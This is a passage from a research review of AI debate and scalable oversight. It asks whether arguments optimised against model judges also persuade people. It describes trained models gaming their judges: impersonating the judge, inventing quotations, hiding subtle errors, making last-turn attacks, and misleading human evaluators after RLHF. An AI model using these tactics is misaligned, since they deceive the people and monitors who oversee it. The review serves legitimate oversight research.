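Harder optimisation can persuade people less than the simple formula predicts. Suppose that one argument in 1,000 contains a trick that adds six standard deviations to the model's score and nothing to people's. In a random sample of arguments, the correlation between the two scores barely changes, from 0.70 to 0.69. A pool of 16 contains the trick only 1.6% of the time, so people's gain is still about 1.22. A pool of 1,000 contains it 63% of the time, and the model then almost always picks an argument with the trick, however good or bad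 the rest of it is. The formula predicts a gain of 2.27 for people, but the actual gain is a little under 1, which is less than they gain from a pool of 16. If the trick also put people off, their gain would be even smaller.

### Trying the arguments on a second model

The easiest way to look for arguments that exploit one particular judge is to show the same arguments to another model. Arnesen and colleagues did this with GPT-4o. The win rates from its judgments correlated with those from the training judge at 0.98 for debaters, but only 0.51 for consultants.

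Changes in the speeches fit these figures. Over training, debaters quoted much more from the story and consultants quoted less, although the consultants' results varied so much that the decrease was barely significant. By the end, 98% of what consultants quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first. Debaters seem to have improved at least partly by presenting more evidence, which GPT-4o also rewarded. Consultants came to persuade the training judge more often while offering less evidence.

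The gap between the debaters' correlation of 0.98 and the consultants' 0.51 is uncertain because each is based on a small number of training stages. With six stages, for example, the 95% confidence intervals would overlap, running from 0.82 to nearly 1 for the debaters and from −0.51 to 0.93 for the consultants. Even these intervals would understate the uncertainty, because they treat successive stages of one training run as independent.

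Consultants' win rates also rose less than debaters', by about 14 points compared with 36. If the judges disagreed by the same amount in both protocols, this narrower range alone would reduce the correlation from 0.98 to about 0.9. The rest of the fall could come from tactics that worked only on the training judge, or from noisier measurement, because each debater's win rate is based on a whole tournament and each consultant's only on its own sessions.

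GPT-4o is also a poor substitute for a person, because language models may share weaknesses that people don't have. Suppose that evidence accounts for 50% of the variation in a model's scores, weaknesses common to language models for 30%, and the judge's own weaknesses for 20%. Two models' scores would correlate at 0.8 with each other and at 0.5 with people's scores. A debater optimised against one of the models could keep 80% of its gain with the other model and 50% with people. This possibility is realistic, since the model judges that Sternlicht and colleagues tested did not accurately reproduce people's rankings of the systems and speakers that the speeches came from.

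Khan and colleagues kept GPT-4-Turbo as the judge but repeated their best-of-N and rewriting methods with GPT-4-base as the preference model, which selects the arguments. When copies of the same debater argued against each other, the judge was less accurate than when GPT-4-Turbo had selected the arguments, and its accuracy rose less clearly with the debaters' skill. The researchers attribute this to the models' different preferences, since the argument that GPT-4-base ranks highest isn't the one that most persuades GPT-4-Turbo.

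GPT-4-base may also be worse at recognising good arguments. Random errors in selection and consistent but different preferences would both lower the correlation between the two models' scores, and this experiment can't separate them. The researchers reused the debaters' Elo ratings from the earlier tournament, although a different preference model might have changed those ratings.

Accuracy went up when the preference model matched the judge, so GPT-4-Turbo's preferences seem to have favoured material that helped it find the true answer. If it had mostly selected tricks that worked on itself, matching would have given both debaters better tricks and left accuracy about the same or lower. Human judges don't match the preference model, so by the same logic they would benefit less than GPT-4-Turbo did from the arguments it selected.

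### What reinforcement learning found in 2026

Reinforcement learning optimizes against a judge much more strongly than best-of-16 does. Kenton and colleagues trained a model about as strong as Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the simplest version, Alice wrote a solution and the judge decided whether her final answer was correct. The judge could solve only about two thirds of these problems itself and never saw the reference answers, which the researchers used only for measurement.

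They tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts carry no information about the truth. Accuracy can make a failing judge look competent. If 70% of Alice's answers are correct, a judge that accepts 95% of them regardless of content is right 68% of the time, but its coefficient is 0.

When Alice had no opponent, her reward kept rising while the judge's coefficient fell and her answers became less accurate. She wrote in an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. She also inserted comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, the critic in other versions of the game. About 90% of her solutions did this when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training. The judge's weights never changed, so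 Alice's text must have caused the evaluations to shrink. In separate runs with a deliberately weakened judge, she wrote lines such as "The judge is convinced".

In the debate version, Bob's reward was the share of the judge's votes that Alice lost. Alice's late solutions no longer showed the same hacking behaviour, although she still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed. The judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and Alice's accuracy held steady instead of declining. Her peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the researchers trained her directly on the reference answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between those last two figures, but the gain was only about 2 points. The steady accuracy probably matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without reference answers can't tell when to stop training.

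Slower training may partly explain this stability. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. But slower training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because her accuracy stopped rising about 40% of the way through training and then stayed level.

Bob also found exploits. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised him for exceeding them. This restored the balance, although at 150 words he started using bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated again. The researchers think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge by default unless developers restrict them.

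Asking Bob to be honest made no lasting difference. Under one set of instructions he was supposed to confirm correct solutions, and under another he was supposed to give the strongest evidence against Alice. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, and he behaved the same under both sets of instructions. Some of his objections correctly pointed out steps that Alice had skipped. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers, and these rarely won a majority of the votes.

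Learning to persuade a judge also seems to carry over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics does. When the researchers trained models on only a fifth of the problems, the model trained on reference answers did much worse on new problems than on the training problems. The model trained on the judge's verdicts had a smaller gap in reward. The researchers suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific to each one. This is a reason to expect a debater to use a successful exploit in everything it writes.

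Training Bob to convince the judge of the truth was harder. The researchers fixed Alice's solutions and trained Bob with the reference answers, rewarding him when the judge reached the correct verdict, but he improved only slowly. When they rewarded him for classifying the solutions himself, he learned to do it reasonably well, so he could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or that the judge was too resistant to changing them.

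A similar project by Wells and colleagues (2026) had a less favourable result. According to Kenton and colleagues, solutions became more accurate while the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the weaker of two judges was Llama-3.1-8B. The critic learned to condemn nearly every solution in strong language. In a version with two critic turns, it first said that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. As training went on, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. This also happened with the stronger judge, but more slowly.

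Solutions can still improve under such a judge, because the proposer learns from differences in reward between its own attempts. If the attacks cut the judge's acceptance of correct solutions from 90% to 30%, and of wrong ones from 50% to 10%, correct solutions would still earn more than wrong ones, so the proposer would learn to produce them. But the critic's high win rate would be almost no evidence that its objections were good or that people would accept them.

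Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues' model had nearly mastered its mathematics problems before training began, and that its hidden reasoning was limited to 768 tokens. The model had little left to learn about the mathematics, so persuasion may have been its easiest way to gain reward. The two projects also used different judges and training methods, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most.

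### Errors that also passed other models

The runs by Kenton and colleagues show which arguments worked on the training judge, but not whether another judge would have accepted them. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this with a single model and no opponent, which is closer to consultancy than to debate. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without a reference answer, and trained on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Zhou kept its accuracy low by requiring a short fixed format that left little room for reasoning. After training, the model approved 94% of its own answers, up from 72%, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

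Zhou then had other models judge the answers. These are the results for one of three training runs:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65.1% | 90.6% | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 19.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 15.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 8.8 |

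Acceptance of wrong answers rose almost as much with Qwen3-8B as with the training judge, while the rise with Llama was about a third as large. The models most closely related to the training judge were the most affected, although Gemma had less room to rise because it accepted so many wrong answers at the start. A second model from the same family may therefore be a poor test of whether an exploit works only on the training judge.

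Judges from different model families also tended to accept the same wrong answers. If their mistakes had been unrelated, Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama would all have accepted a given wrong answer about 47% of the time after training (0.906 × 0.918 × 0.568). They did so 55% of the time, up from 44% before training. Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, so making an answer look more plausible raises its score with all of them.

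When Zhou trained against three judges and rewarded only answers that all three accepted, the share of wrong answers that passed all three rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the reward, accepted 85% of the wrong answers after this training, up from 56%. In the three-part model, requiring several judges to agree makes weaknesses specific to one judge less useful and directs the optimisation towards those they share. If people share those weaknesses too, a debater's persuasiveness will transfer better to people after this training, and it will also mislead them more.

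The errors that passed were mistakes in arithmetic, not tricks of presentation. They were neatly set out and shorter on average than the errors from before training, so a word limit like the one that restrained Bob would do little to stop them.

Selection alone can also exploit a judge when the judge is weak and nobody argues the other side. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and choose the ones it judged correct. With one program per problem, its approval rate was 20 percentage points above the true success rate. With the best of 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

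Training did not always lead to exploitation, however. When Zhou repeated it with Gemma-3-12B as both the model and its judge, the judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose in three of five runs and stayed flat in the other two. A single run without such a rise is therefore weak evidence that a training method is safe.

### What researchers know about people

Most of these experiments had only model judges, so there is little evidence about how people respond to the same tactics.

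| Tactic | Model judges | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Writing more | GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite favoured longer arguments | Khan and colleagues compared debates with short arguments and debates with long ones, but not a long argument against a short one |
| Repeating quotations | Arnesen's consultants repeated more as they won over the training judge more often | In Khan and colleagues' trials, repeated quotations from the true side were a common problem in debates that people judged wrongly |
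| Relying on quotations that failed the check | Khan and colleagues' model judges sometimes believed them | People sometimes believed consultants who had no plausible evidence, but nobody measured the effect of unverified quotations separately |
| Impersonating the judge or the critic | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite rewarded solutions that did this | Kenton and colleagues report only a model's verdicts |
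| Capitals, bold type and accusations | A weakened Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was easily swayed by a critic who used them | Kenton and colleagues report only a model's verdicts |
| Agreeing first and attacking in the final turn | Llama-3.1-8B increasingly rejected correct solutions | Wells and colleagues used only model judges |
| Neat but wrong calculations | Qwen, Gemma and Llama models accepted them more often after training | Zhou reports only models' verdicts |

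The evidence on repetition is indirect. In the debates that people judged wrongly, Khan and colleagues noticed that the debater defending the true answer often reused quotations instead of presenting new ones. This suggests that human judges find repetition less persuasive than new evidence, but the researchers didn't compare debaters who repeated themselves with debaters who didn't.

Khan and colleagues removed the most obvious exploits before the main human trial by limiting word counts, checking quotations, randomizing answer positions and making turns simultaneous. GPT-4-Turbo usually wrote close to 100 words, so neither debater could win by writing far more, and because turns were simultaneous, neither had the last word. These precautions made sense for a study of debate, but they left few chances to find tactics that worked on GPT-4-Turbo and not on people.

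The first four of the smaller human trials had no enforced word limit, and people were about as accurate in them as in the later ones. This is mildly reassuring, but accuracy can easily miss exploits when a model debates a copy of itself, because both sides can use the same trick and the effects may cancel out.

One of the project's researchers expected that debaters trying to persuade a model judge would try odd strategies. The human trials are only weak evidence against this, because selecting from 16 candidates under these rules gave such strategies few chances to appear.

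### How debate rules can remove exploits

An opponent helps mainly by giving the judge a second argument to compare with the first. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported claim is easier to notice beside a well-supported one. A consultant that wins through repetition or confident assertion can keep doing so whether its answer is true or false. A debater that tries this can lose to an opponent with better evidence, so training rewards these tactics less. Arnesen and colleagues think this may explain part of debate's small advantage over double consultancy, where the models train without an opponent.

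Letting the opponent reply helped more when the judge was weak. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or claiming that she had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. When Alice could reply, the judge's verdicts stayed more reliable and her first solutions were more accurate, but her replies also used capitals, bold type and accusations. With the stronger judge, the extra turn didn't help, because its verdicts stayed reliable without it.

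The opponent may also need to learn alongside the debater. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, untrained critics gave no better results than having no critic. In Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments, results differed little between optimised critics and critics that only followed a prompt. This may be because a solver can learn to get past a fixed critic over a long training run, but not in a single round of selection.

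An opponent with the last word can use it to mislead, as the critic in the project by Wells and colleagues did. If both sides submitted their final statements at the same time, neither would have that advantage. Another option is to penalise a critic when the proposer shows that an objection is spurious, but this works only if the judge can recognise a good rebuttal.

Checking quotations against the source catches fabricated evidence but not strained interpretation. In one debate, two copies of Arnesen and colleagues' trained model argued over whether a family was travelling as missionaries or to make money. The debater for the missionary answer relied on a remark about having "all the babies we want", and its opponent relied on the grandfather's boast about a hundred million dollars. Software can confirm that such lines appear in the story, but the judge still has to decide whether they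 support the conclusion. The same kind of check could have caught Bob's invented quotations, since Alice's solution was available for comparison.

Word limits are effective against length, but a subtle mathematical error can take more than 150 words to explain, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their limits may have prevented useful criticism. Other changes backfired. When Alice worked alone and had to write her solution in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one also led to faster hacking, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness.

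Changing how the judge works can be more powerful than restricting the debaters, if the judge is capable enough. In Zhou's experiments, telling Qwen3-4B to recompute the answer before judging still left it accepting 71.9% of wrong answers. When it first had to write down an answer of its own, with the solution still in view, it accepted only 1.2%. If a judge reaches its own answer independently and accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its rate of false acceptance therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems:

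false acceptance rate ≤ 1 − accuracy when solving alone

Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems when it could reason freely, so the limit was about 7%. In the coding experiment, the same rule helped the larger judges but made the weakest one worse, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong.

This safeguard helps little in debates about stories the judge can't see. Khan and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo judge was right only 48% of the time without a transcript, so the safeguard would limit false acceptance only to 52%. It also defeats the purpose of debate on questions the judge can't answer alone. It fits best where a judge could find the answer but tends to trust what it is shown.

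Another common suggestion is to use several different judges. Carro and colleagues cite work by Voudouris and colleagues showing that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and note that diverse juries may reduce this risk. Zhou's results show that this approach is limited when all the judges are models. Adding people would help only if they don't share the models' weaknesses.

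Some arguments might mislead every judge, not just those with a particular weakness. Arnesen and colleagues warn that stronger debaters could confuse the judge and prolong the debate, a problem earlier researchers called obfuscated arguments. A debater might build a long chain of reasoning with a flaw that neither its opponent nor the judge can locate. Checking quotations wouldn't expose the flaw, and a tight word limit could make it harder for an honest opponent to explain why the argument is suspect.

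## Models trained on model feedback and then tested on people, outside debate

Nobody appears to have tested trained debaters on people, but four projects outside debate have optimised a model's output against an automatic judge and then measured the effect on human readers. In two of them, the judge was trained only on which answers were correct. The other two mostly used rewards based on how people had responded, so those rewards probably already reflected some human weaknesses.

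### Sentences chosen to convince a reading model

In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) asked the earliest version of the question, whether evidence that convinces a model would also convince a person. They used two sets of English reading exams, RACE (four answers per question) and DREAM (three). Each agent had to defend one answer, right or wrong, by picking the sentence from the passage that most raised a judge model's confidence in it. The agents were therefore like debaters who can quote the passage but can't make arguments.

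The strongest judges were two sizes of the language model BERT, trained on the exams' correct answers. A "search" agent tested every sentence on the judge and chose the most effective one. A "learned" agent, trained on the judge's responses to sentences, predicted the most effective one without running the judge.

People recruited online then read the question, the possible answers and a single chosen sentence. Five people responded for each answer to each of 100 questions per exam. This is how often they chose the answer that the agent was defending:

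| Who chose the sentence | RACE, right answer | RACE, wrong answer | DREAM, right answer | DREAM, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no sentence shown) | 52.5% | 15.8% | 43.3% | 28.4% |
| A person | 75.1% | 30.4% | 84.9% | 33.5% |
| Search agent, smaller BERT | 68.4% | 28.4% | 82.5% | 34.6% |
| Search agent, larger BERT | 71.0% | 29.9% | 79.4% | 38.7% |
| Learned agent, predicting the smaller BERT's confidence | 74.6% | 31.1% | 77.3% | 36.3% |

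The sentences the agents chose persuaded people about as well as sentences chosen by a person, although the training used no human verdicts. Persuasiveness can therefore transfer to people from a judge trained only to answer questions.

Perez and colleagues concluded that agents support right answers more easily than wrong ones, but the learned agent's sentences clearly helped right answers more only on DREAM. On RACE, people often chose the right answer before reading any sentence. Compared with those initial choices, the sentences multiplied the odds of people choosing the agent's answer by about 2.7 when it was right and 2.4 when it was wrong. On DREAM, the figures were about 4.5 and 1.4.

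The search agent had direct access to the smaller BERT and was especially good at convincing it. On RACE, however, people chose the search agent's answer 38.4% of the time across right and wrong answers, compared with 42.0% for the learned agent. Perez and colleagues suggest that the search sometimes found sentences that exploited quirks of the judge model, while the learned agent missed these because they were hard to predict. If so, the learned agent persuaded people more because it was less exactly optimised for the judge model. But the difference is only just larger than the margin of error would be if each agent's 2,000 answers were independent, and these answers covered only 100 questions. The difference also didn't appear on DREAM.

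The judge had exploitable quirks. For example, in one short DREAM dialogue about the future of humans and machines, three agents each found a sentence that made the larger BERT more than 99% confident in a different answer.

In a further test, competing agents each picked sentences to support their own answer, taking account of what the others had already picked, and people read the combined selection instead of the passage. With the smaller BERT as the judge during selection, people answered 69.9% of RACE questions and 83.8% of DREAM questions correctly. When software picked the sentences most similar to the question, people scored 69.7% and 79.1%. Competition may have helped a little on DREAM but made no difference on RACE.

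More persuasive agents didn't reliably make people more accurate. On DREAM, agents that searched with the larger BERT were slightly more persuasive overall than those that searched with the smaller one, but this advantage came entirely from agents supporting wrong answers. People who read the combined selections of the larger BERT's agents were right 75.0% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the smaller BERT's agents. On RACE, the larger BERT's agents were more persuasive, and people were also slightly more accurate.

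### Solutions that a small model can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, moved from choosing sentences to writing full solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. At OpenAI, they trained a large "prover" to write solutions that a much smaller "verifier" could check. They wanted two properties:

- Completeness: the helpful prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
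- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind can produce.

Neither property holds perfectly for real models, so the researchers trained towards approximate versions over several rounds. In each round, they first trained the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. They then used reinforcement learning to train the prover both to solve problems correctly in a "helpful" role and to include a subtle flaw that changed the answer in a "sneaky" role. The next round's verifier learned partly from these solutions.

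The prover's reward combined the verifier's score with the correct answer. If V′ is a solution's score minus the average score for solutions to the same problem in the same role, then

- reward = V′ if V′ is above zero and the solution is right or wrong as its role requires
- reward = −V′ if V′ is above zero and the solution doesn't fit its role
- reward = −1 if V′ is zero or below

The prover therefore gained from being right, or from being wrong in the sneaky role, only when it was more convincing than usual. A debater's reward, by contrast, usually contains no direct information about the true answer.

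In the main human test, Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgements from about 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution without a calculator or scratch paper. As training progressed, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they judged its solutions about as accurately as the untrained model's, even though the trained prover solved more problems.

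So the helpful prover was no easier to check than the model it started from, though training with the verifier prevented the loss of clarity caused by training only for correct answers. A prover trained that way solved the most problems, but its solutions became long and hard to follow. According to OpenAI's summary, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

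Kirchner and colleagues call the helpful prover's lower accuracy a "legibility tax". They suggest avoiding it by having one model solve the problem and another explain the solution. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* follows this approach by training a "translator" to turn a fixed solver's work into a form that is easier to check.

The evidence about the sneaky prover is much weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten people had one minute per solution and judged the rounds in order over about a month. They caught most of the false solutions at first, but their accuracy fell in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Fatigue is the main worry, because practice should have raised accuracy.

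The same pilot included provers with no assigned role, which the researchers rewarded only for the verifier's score. People's accuracy on these solutions didn't change significantly over three rounds. This is weak evidence against fatigue as an explanation, because fatigue should have lowered accuracy here too. But clearer solutions could have offset the fatigue, and ten people are too few to settle the question.

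Some of the sneaky prover's solutions suggest why people might have found later ones harder to catch. An early solution, about how many of 120 glasses of lemonade were left after a sale, included speculation about the seller's relatives and the meaning of the word "lemonade", but the verifier still scored it highly. A later one, about how much paint three rooms needed, set out every step clearly but gave 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the buyers paid for four gallons when three would have been enough. Not every late solution was as plausible. One calculated the number of days from November 1 to February 28 by subtracting 11 from 28, and got 14.

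Each new verifier was trained on the earlier tricks, so nonsense about lemonade would have become less useful to the prover. In the three-part model of a judge's score, retraining removes weaknesses that only the verifier has and leaves those it shares with people. Retraining a judge against known exploits remains sensible, but the misleading arguments that still work afterwards may be the ones most likely to transfer to people.

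The verifier's size also mattered. In the runs behind the main human test, the verifier's pretraining had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. A much smaller verifier made training unstable. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool, and the prover solved problems well but wrote solutions that were hard to follow. This suggests that a more capable judge is not necessarily a better stand-in for a hurried person, though Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out poor training settings as the cause.

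### Rewards based on people's responses

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to write answers that an automatic reward would rate highly, without asking them to deceive anyone. They used three rewards, two of them for questions about QuALITY stories and one for programming problems:

| Task | Reward | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
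| QuALITY, task-specific | A model that predicts whether people will accept an answer and its argument | 8,525 examples from the human verdicts collected by Khan and colleagues |
| QuALITY, general | A model that predicts which of two responses people will prefer | 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on models' responses |
| Programming | One point if a program passes the two simplest tests for the problem | A rule designed to imitate how people checked programs in a pilot |

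The programming reward involved no model of human judgement, but its verdicts correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts. True correctness correlated less with human verdicts, at 0.49.

The story models had 7 billion parameters and began by imitating arguments from Michael and colleagues' debate experiments. After reinforcement learning, 35 people judged their answers with the story in front of them and three minutes for each question. For programming, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers compared each model's output before and after training on 250 questions. Correctness barely improved, but people's judgements changed considerably:

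| Task | Rise in human approval | Human error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task, made more errors after the model's training, so the increase was not due to a few gullible people. The error rates look worse partly because Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as a rejection, so they recorded evaluators who were unsure about a correct answer as mistaken.

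The approval and error rates show where the mistakes came from. Approvals consist of correct and wrong outputs that people accepted, while errors consist of wrong outputs accepted and correct ones rejected. If correctness stays the same, then

rise in wrong outputs accepted = (rise in approval + rise in error) / 2

rise in correct outputs rejected = (rise in error − rise in approval) / 2

Both are shares of all outputs, and for the task-specific reward they come to about 10.8 and 4.8 points. Training against predicted human verdicts seems to have made wrong outputs more convincing and right ones slightly less so, though the 4.8 points represent only about 12 of 250 outputs and could be due to chance. For the other two rewards, nearly all the extra errors came from accepting wrong outputs.

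When Wen and colleagues instead trained the models on true correctness, the models became more accurate and people accepted wrong outputs much less often than after training on the imperfect rewards. So whether reinforcement learning misleads people probably depends on the reward. But the explanations in the story task also became less convincing, because that reward did not encourage good explanations.

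People's comments revealed some of the tactics. The story models invented evidence, chose misleading passages and argued more consistently for wrong answers. One presented invented statistics about open-access publishing as quotations, and an evaluator accepted them as evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator came up with, although training had never used those tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

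The experiment's design may partly explain the invented quotations. Wen and colleagues list the question, the possible answers and the argument as training inputs for the story task, but not the story. If the reward model wasn't given the story, it couldn't distinguish genuine quotations from invented ones. It was trained on human verdicts from sessions in which software checked quotations, so people had good reason to trust the verified ones. The reward model could therefore learn to favor arguments with quotations, whether or not the quotations were genuine.

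To measure persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Most of them then talked with a language model that argued for a set position. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 56,283 such conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion. They used this reward model to choose the best of 12 or 20 replies at each turn, but not for reinforcement learning.

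The selection is about as strong as Khan and colleagues' best-of-16. In theory, it can shift a model's output by up to 1.6 nats per reply with 12 candidates and 2.0 with 20, compared with 1.8 for best-of-16. The judge is very different, because it learned from the outcome the researchers wanted to change.

Selection increased the effect of two open Llama models on people's opinions by 2.32 points. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as that of a version of GPT-4o. Imitating the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant.

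For models that companies such as OpenAI had already refined, selection added only 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies were more alike, so the reward model had less to choose from. This may be relevant to the human trials of debate, which mostly used GPT-4-Turbo. If a judge trained on people's reactions adds so little to effects that average about 9 points, a judge without that training may also add little, at least outside factual questions about stories. That could help explain why people were about equally accurate with selected and unselected GPT-4 debaters, although accuracy and persuasiveness aren't the same.

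Selection also caused a 2.2-percentage-point drop in the share of the Llama models' factual claims that were rated accurate. The models made 1.15 more claims per conversation, which fits the broader finding that models were most persuasive when they offered a lot of information. But the added claims probably explain only a small part of the 2.32-point gain in persuasion. Across different prompts, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change, so 1.15 claims would account for roughly 0.35 points.

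False claims may not have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to invent information, it made less accurate claims but was no more persuasive. Selecting for persuasion may favour more confident or more relevant replies that happen to contain more errors.

### Which comparisons with debate hold

| Study | What the judge learned from | Opponent | How researchers could check the truth |
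|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | Correct answers | Rival agents in one test, but no arguments | Answer key; every sentence was genuine |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Correct answers | None | Answer key, which also affected the prover's reward |
| Wen and colleagues | Human verdicts or preferences; for programming, a rule imitating people | None | Answer key or full set of tests |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Changes in people's opinions | None, though the person could reply | No correct opinion, but they could check factual claims |

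Khan and colleagues used a general-purpose model that was simply told to judge, but none of these four experiments did. The two with rewards based on people's responses are most relevant to debaters trained against a judge that has learned from human verdicts. Such a reward builds in some transfer, so these results probably overstate how well persuasiveness would transfer from an ordinary model judge. The other two experiments show that some transfer can happen without human verdicts, but their judges were specialized for a single task.

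Most of the tests also resemble consultancy, because people heard from one model and had no opponent to point out its mistakes. The tests show that a model's skill at misleading an automatic judge can transfer to people. How much an opponent's reply would reduce this effect probably depends on the tactic.

Invented quotations should be easy to refute, since software can check them. A faulty program is also easy to refute, because the opponent needs only one input on which it fails. A misleading selection of genuine passages is harder, because the opponent must find the missing context, explain why it matters and persuade a judge who hasn't read the story.

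A large number of claims could be even harder for an opponent to answer. In the most persuasive conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, the model made about 22 factual claims per conversation, and roughly 30% were inaccurate. An opponent could not properly refute those six or seven false claims in a 150-word turn. Giving both debaters the same word limit would reduce the advantage of making many claims, but a false claim often takes fewer words than its correction.

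Of these human tests, only the one with sentence-picking agents had rival sides. Its mixed results suggest that having rivals select evidence isn't enough to make people more accurate. But the agents couldn't explain why an opponent's sentence was misleading, so the test provides little evidence on whether replies help.

The helpful prover's clearer solutions are weak evidence about debate, because its reward used an answer key. The prover rewarded only for the verifier's score is a fairer comparison, and people's accuracy in judging its solutions didn't change significantly.

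Time limits also make the comparison harder. People had 45 seconds to judge a mathematics solution and three minutes to judge a QuALITY answer, while judges in Khan and colleagues' debates had no such limit. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were already wrong on more than 40% of the QuALITY questions before reinforcement learning. More careful judges might have resisted some of the tactics, although the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and still made more mistakes.

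The closest match in the debate research is the work by Arnesen and colleagues, who also trained a small Llama model against a judge that had learned from human verdicts. Their consultants did poorly with GPT-4o, which suggested that the consultants' tactics worked mainly on the training judge. Wen and colleagues' results raise the possibility that a judge trained on human verdicts shares weaknesses with people that GPT-4o lacks, in which case tactics that fail on GPT-4o could still work on people. Testing on a second model could then make a consultant seem less misleading than it is.
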